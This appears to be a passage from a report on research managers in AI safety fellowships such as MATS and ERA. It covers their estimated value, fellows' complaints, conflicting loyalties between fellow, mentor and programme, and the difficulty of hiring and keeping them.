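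A comparison group would help show how much research managers (RMs) contribute. The fellows whose winter mentors had no RM would make a poor comparison group, because the groups were small and the mentors differed in other ways too. A programme could instead assign RMs at random to half of its research groups, offer the others optional coaching, and have outsiders grade the results without knowing which groups had an RM. A trial with 60 fellows might still miss an effect of 10%, but combining several cohorts could detect it.

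None of these reports gives the cost of RMs, so even a reliable estimate of the benefit could not be compared with it. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* gives the funder's recommended amount for ERA's programme, £661,720, but no separate figure for research management.

The winter answers allow a rough estimate of the break-even price. Fellows and mentors together valued the service at about $184,000, or $3,300 for each fellow who responded. At Holmes's later rate of an hour and a half per fellow each week, ten weeks would take 15 hours of an RM's time, so the stated benefits would cover a cost of up to about $220 an hour. Using medians instead, and splitting each mentor's $3,000 among three fellows, lowers the limit to about $130. An RM's pay could plausibly fit under either limit. But Holmes spent less than half the week on direct research management,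 so the margin would be much smaller for a programme that counted the whole salary as the cost of these meetings.

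## Where does the arrangement fall short?

ERA's 2023 fellows gave the fullest list of complaints in an anonymous survey after the programme, which most of the roughly 30 fellows answered. ERA reported that respondents rated research management highly, but it published no scores and acknowledged that those who did not answer may have been more critical. Anonymity was also limited because each research manager had only four or five fellows who could have made a remark about them.

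Fellows mostly valued having someone available. They praised research managers who came to them without being asked, commented quickly on drafts and questioned their plans in a supportive way. They liked having several managers in the office, and got introductions to researchers and news of jobs through them. Some fellows benefited most from informal conversations about the field.

Several complaints concerned the research managers' lack of seniority. ERA doubted that more senior people would have wanted the job, and noted that it had first called the role "Cause Area Lead", which may have attracted a different set of applicants. Some fellows found parts of the programme unprofessional, such as urgent last-minute messages and the lack of a standard way to approach possible mentors.

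One fellow and their RM had different levels of ambition for the project. Another fellow felt their RM was not very invested in the work, apparently because the two had different outlooks. ERA considered neither case serious but wanted to notice such mismatches earlier in future.

Fellows also proposed more frequent meetings between the fellow, the mentor and the RM. Without them, the mentor and the RM can give conflicting advice without knowing it. Suppose the actuary's mentor tells her on Monday to interview five more underwriters, and on Wednesday her RM helps her cut the plan to finish on time. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the actuary, who is the least experienced of the three, has to choose between them.

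One style of management could not have met every request. Some fellows liked a hands-off RM, while others wanted more reminders of the ambitious goals they had started with. ERA thought an RM's value to a fellow probably depended on how involved the mentor was, how well the RM knew the field and how much support the fellow felt they needed.

### When mentors step back

Mentors were less involved in MATS's extension phase, which ran from April to July 2024. Nearly half of its 36 fellows worked remotely. MATS surveyed 16 fellows, mostly from the London office, towards the end of the phase, and surveyed or interviewed 18 about five months later.

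MATS concluded that research managers helped more in the extension than in the main programme, largely because fellows saw less of their mentors and had to work more independently. That fits ERA's explanation, although MATS published no ratings with which to compare the two phases.

Some fellows, especially junior ones who had rarely worked with a manager, did not know what to use their RM for. MATS decided that its RMs should give these junior fellows more explicit guidance. Some fellows also wanted RMs to contact them more actively, so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". A fellow who has never had a manager may not realise that they can go to their RM when their mentor doesn't respond.

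RMs also missed a chance to introduce some new fellows to an earlier fellow whose research they were extending. MATS estimated that a conversation at the start could have saved the new fellows several weeks. It thought an RM could make such introductions among their own fellows, but that doing so across whole cohorts would be difficult.

About 75% of the extension fellows published their results in some form, such as a paper, blog post or code. MATS gave two accounts of how many had peer-reviewed work. In one, conferences accepted work from 57% of those who published, which would be about 43% of all extension fellows. In the other, 57% of all extension fellows published a peer-reviewed paper.

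Neither version measures what the RMs contributed, because every fellow had one and there was no comparison group. MATS had also chosen these fellows partly on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and their success in winning outside funding. They had already done ten weeks of work and had four more months to finish it, so many would presumably have published without an RM.

### When the research manager doesn't know the field

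A research manager (RM) can keep a project on schedule while it heads towards a worthless result. Suppose a fellow builds a detector for lies told by a language model and reports 95% accuracy, but the test examples are near-copies of the training examples, so the detector may not work on much else. A specialist would probably check for near-copies first, whereas an RM who asks who would use the detector, what the main uncertainty is and what comes next would not discover them.

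In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, beyarkay (2026), a MATS fellow from January to March of that year, describes weekly sessions of just under an hour in which a pair of fellows presented their latest experiments to their mentors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. beyarkay often found it "a little soul-crushing" to learn in these sessions that a full day's work had been doomed from the start.

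Some of the errors came from relying on an AI coding tool. When beyarkay used it to run four substantial experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws because one person could not supervise them properly. beyarkay does not say whether the RM heard about those experiments, but an RM who asked only how much the fellow had done would have thought the week went well. As fellows hand more of their coding to AI, progress checks probably reveal less about whether the results are sound.

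Some RMs, including Holmes, reply that an RM can often help without deep technical knowledge. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, written by a MATS RM, treats a desire to help people as essential but knowledge of AI safety as something an RM can learn. The MATS RM prefers the title "research coach", because the mentor discusses the research and the coach helps with everything else.

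That division works only if the mentor has time to notice a bad direction. The same RM says that fellows and mentors meet for 30 minutes a week by default. In winter 2023-24, the median fellow reported spending two hours a week communicating with their mentor, according to Rocket and colleagues. Half an hour may only be enough time for the mentor to hear a result, while two hours also leaves room to look at the data behind it.

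A programme can also hire RMs who know the field. ERA now describes its RMs as active researchers, and in its 2025 advert it expected applicants to have a strong background in AI safety. This should help, but ERA still offers feedback from RMs only "where their expertise overlaps" with the project. The advert listed eight possible topics for technical projects alone, from studying how models work internally to making them forget dangerous knowledge, so an RM could be expert in two of them and a beginner in the rest.

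The RM's knowledge strongly shaped the projects of some of ERA's 2023 fellows, while others needed it less. The lawyer at Pivotal was content with a non-specialist RM, but also had close guidance from a mentor. An RM's lack of subject knowledge presumably does the most harm when the mentor is hard to reach.

### Answering to the fellow, the mentor and the programme

Before MATS had research managers, its coaches kept their support separate from anyone who evaluated fellows, including mentors, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*. A research manager cannot keep that separation, because part of the job is telling the mentor how the project is going. MATS has relied instead on fellows' consent and on research managers leaving sensitive details out of their notes.

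Consent has limits because of the RM's position between fellow and mentor, although no fellow quoted here reports running into them. A fellow might ask the RM not to tell the mentor that she is exhausted. If she then misses a deadline, the mentor will ask the RM why, and the RM must either give an incomplete answer or break the agreement. The answer could also affect whether the mentor endorses her for the extension, even if the RM has no say in that decision.

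Fellows may find exhaustion particularly hard to admit. beyarkay estimated that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays, and sometimes 14, plus more hours at weekends, but found this surprisingly sustainable. A fellow who found these hours unsustainable might be reluctant to say so to a research manager who talks to their mentor.

The RM also works for the programme. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* explains that part of the RM's job at MATS is to pass on information so that the programme can follow fellows' engagement. beyarkay compares MATS to a broker that has to attract both good mentors and good fellows, with the RM representing it in many matters between them. Holmes saw an RM's core responsibility as being to the fellows, and spoke up for their needs within MATS. But MATS also needs well-known mentors to return, so the RM may feel pressure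 to smooth things over if one of them neglects a fellow. This is an inference from the incentives, not a reported case.

The conflict takes other forms elsewhere. At ERA, the RM chooses the mentor, so a fellow who complains about the match is also criticising the RM's decision. At GovAI, RMs may take on the extra task of recommending candidates for jobs at other organisations, so a fellow who admits to struggling could be confiding in someone who will later make those recommendations.

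Programmes can give fellows someone else to talk to. In winter 2023-24, MATS had a community manager who dealt with conflicts and emotional difficulties, and Rocket and colleagues wanted to keep that work separate from evaluation where appropriate. ERA has a community associate. In its 2025 adverts, ERA asked applicants for a similar post, community health lead, to maintain confidentiality, but did not mention confidentiality in the research manager's job.

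Many fellows trusted their RMs anyway. ERA's 2023 fellows reported feeling safe to raise concerns, and one MATS fellow particularly valued having someone to "safely talk with about various dilemmas and confusions". But these comments come from fellows who did open up, and those who kept quiet had little reason to explain why in a survey run by the programme.

### When the mentor is absent or the fellow needs little help

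In beyarkay's experience, mentors were often unavailable except for a weekly project update and occasional free moments to answer messages. An RM can help a fellow use that time well, but often can't answer the questions the fellow was saving for the mentor.

A research manager can fill part of the gap when a mentor gives limited guidance. One fellow in winter 2023-24, whose mentor knew the project only at a high level, got enough guidance from the research manager, another fellow and conversations with others in the cohort. A different fellow, whose mentors left the research direction open, felt "mostly on my own".

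Former extension fellows advised their successors to plan for a mentor's absence and to discuss in advance how much support to expect. Programmes can also find a second expert. ERA sometimes arranges extra advisers for projects that span several fields, and its 2025 advert allowed for RMs to mentor fellows themselves. An RM who does this is acting as another mentor, which helps only if they know the subject.

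An RM would also struggle to replace a mentor's reference. In interviews in late 2025, employers and funders told MATS that they gave substantial weight to evaluations from AI safety researchers whose judgement they knew. beyarkay, who had no first-author papers at leading conferences and no formal research experience, thought working towards a good reference was far more valuable than applying for jobs during the programme. An RM can vouch for a fellow's reliability, but probably not for the quality of their ideas unless the RM is also a known researcher.

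Fellows who already work well alone have less to gain. One was the experienced researcher who saw little use in the winter meetings, and MATS found others in the extension who needed minimal support.

Close support might make independence harder to recognise. Some of the organisations MATS interviewed said that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. If an RM helps set the weekly goals and prepares the fellow for each mentor meeting, an employer may find it even harder to tell which kind of researcher the fellow is. This is an inference, and an RM who teaches good habits could have the opposite effect.

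MATS staff have discussed a similar trade-off. When an RM manages the relationship with the mentor for the fellow, the fellow has more time for research but gets less practice at a skill they will need in most jobs. One staff member was reluctant to spend much time teaching this skill during the crowded main programme, but suggested a workshop towards the end or some teaching during the extension.

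RMs also help fellows whose mentors aren't distant. beyarkay's team was unusually close. It spent about five of its 12 weeks exploring ideas, and its members went hiking together. beyarkay still called the RMs "very surprisingly helpful" and thought of them more as life coaches with research specialisms than as ordinary managers. The praise is brief, though, and doesn't include an example of anything the team's own RM did.

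### Finding and keeping research managers

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours said research management seemed to be "a substantial bottleneck" in AI safety. The work requires some familiarity with the research, interpersonal skills and management experience, and people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. MATS's interviews in late 2025 also pointed to growing demand for people who facilitate research and manage projects across organisations. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* reports that research managers were in high demand, "at least at MATS", and its author received an offer from MATS about three months after first missing out.

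All this evidence depends heavily on MATS, which hires research managers itself. 80,000 Hours relayed the views of MATS's Ryan Kidd, though it added that they matched what it was hearing from other leaders. None of these accounts gives the number of vacancies or how long they take to fill.

If each of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026 had an RM, and each RM supported six fellows at a time in three programmes a year, the fellowships would need roughly 110 to 140 RMs. At GovAI's load of 10 to 15 fellows per RM, they would need roughly 45 to 85. The true demand is probably lower because not every fellowship uses RMs. Would-be fellows, by contrast, are plentiful, and GovAI alone gets nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places.

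Many of the advertised jobs are temporary:

- Pivotal Research sought RMs for its winter 2025 fellowship on contracts that ended in March 2025, with an option to extend. The full-time salary was £42,000 a year.
- ERA's 2025 posts ran from November to May, with the possibility of a permanent job afterwards. They paid at a rate of £62,000 to £75,000 a year, and RMs could work full-time or as contractors for 10 to 20 hours a week.
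- *Research Manager, AI Governance*, an advert with an April 2026 deadline, offered early-career applicants a part-time, fixed-term job guiding 8 to 14 fellows.

In 2026, GovAI advertised a full-time job with no stated end date, at £83,000 to £105,000. It was also willing to start promising applicants in a more junior role if they were not ready for all the responsibilities. These jobs differ too much in hours and duties to show a trend in pay, though the higher pay at GovAI might reflect competition for research managers.

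Short contracts can attract people who would never leave research permanently. The RM who had looked after six MARS groups recommended spending about three months in the job, because researchers see how several teams work before returning to their own projects. The same RM acknowledged that the job does nothing for a researcher's own agenda and that managing people can be emotionally taxing. Programmes that recruit this way get RMs who know the research, but many will leave soon after learning how to manage fellows.

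Permanent staff move on too. Holmes has left MATS to become an RM at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where the role is quite different. Another former RM is now chief of staff at MATS. Rocket and colleagues mention a third, who had left the role by the time they published their winter results. These cases don't give a turnover rate, and the first two people still use their experience in the field.

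How much an RM's departure affects fellows depends on what the RM did. A new RM at MATS can take over a weekly check-in fairly easily, because the fellow already has a mentor and a project. At ERA, the RM also finds the mentors. A successor can use the network ERA has built over several years, but when an RM's contract ends in May, their knowledge of which mentors answered their messages may leave with them.
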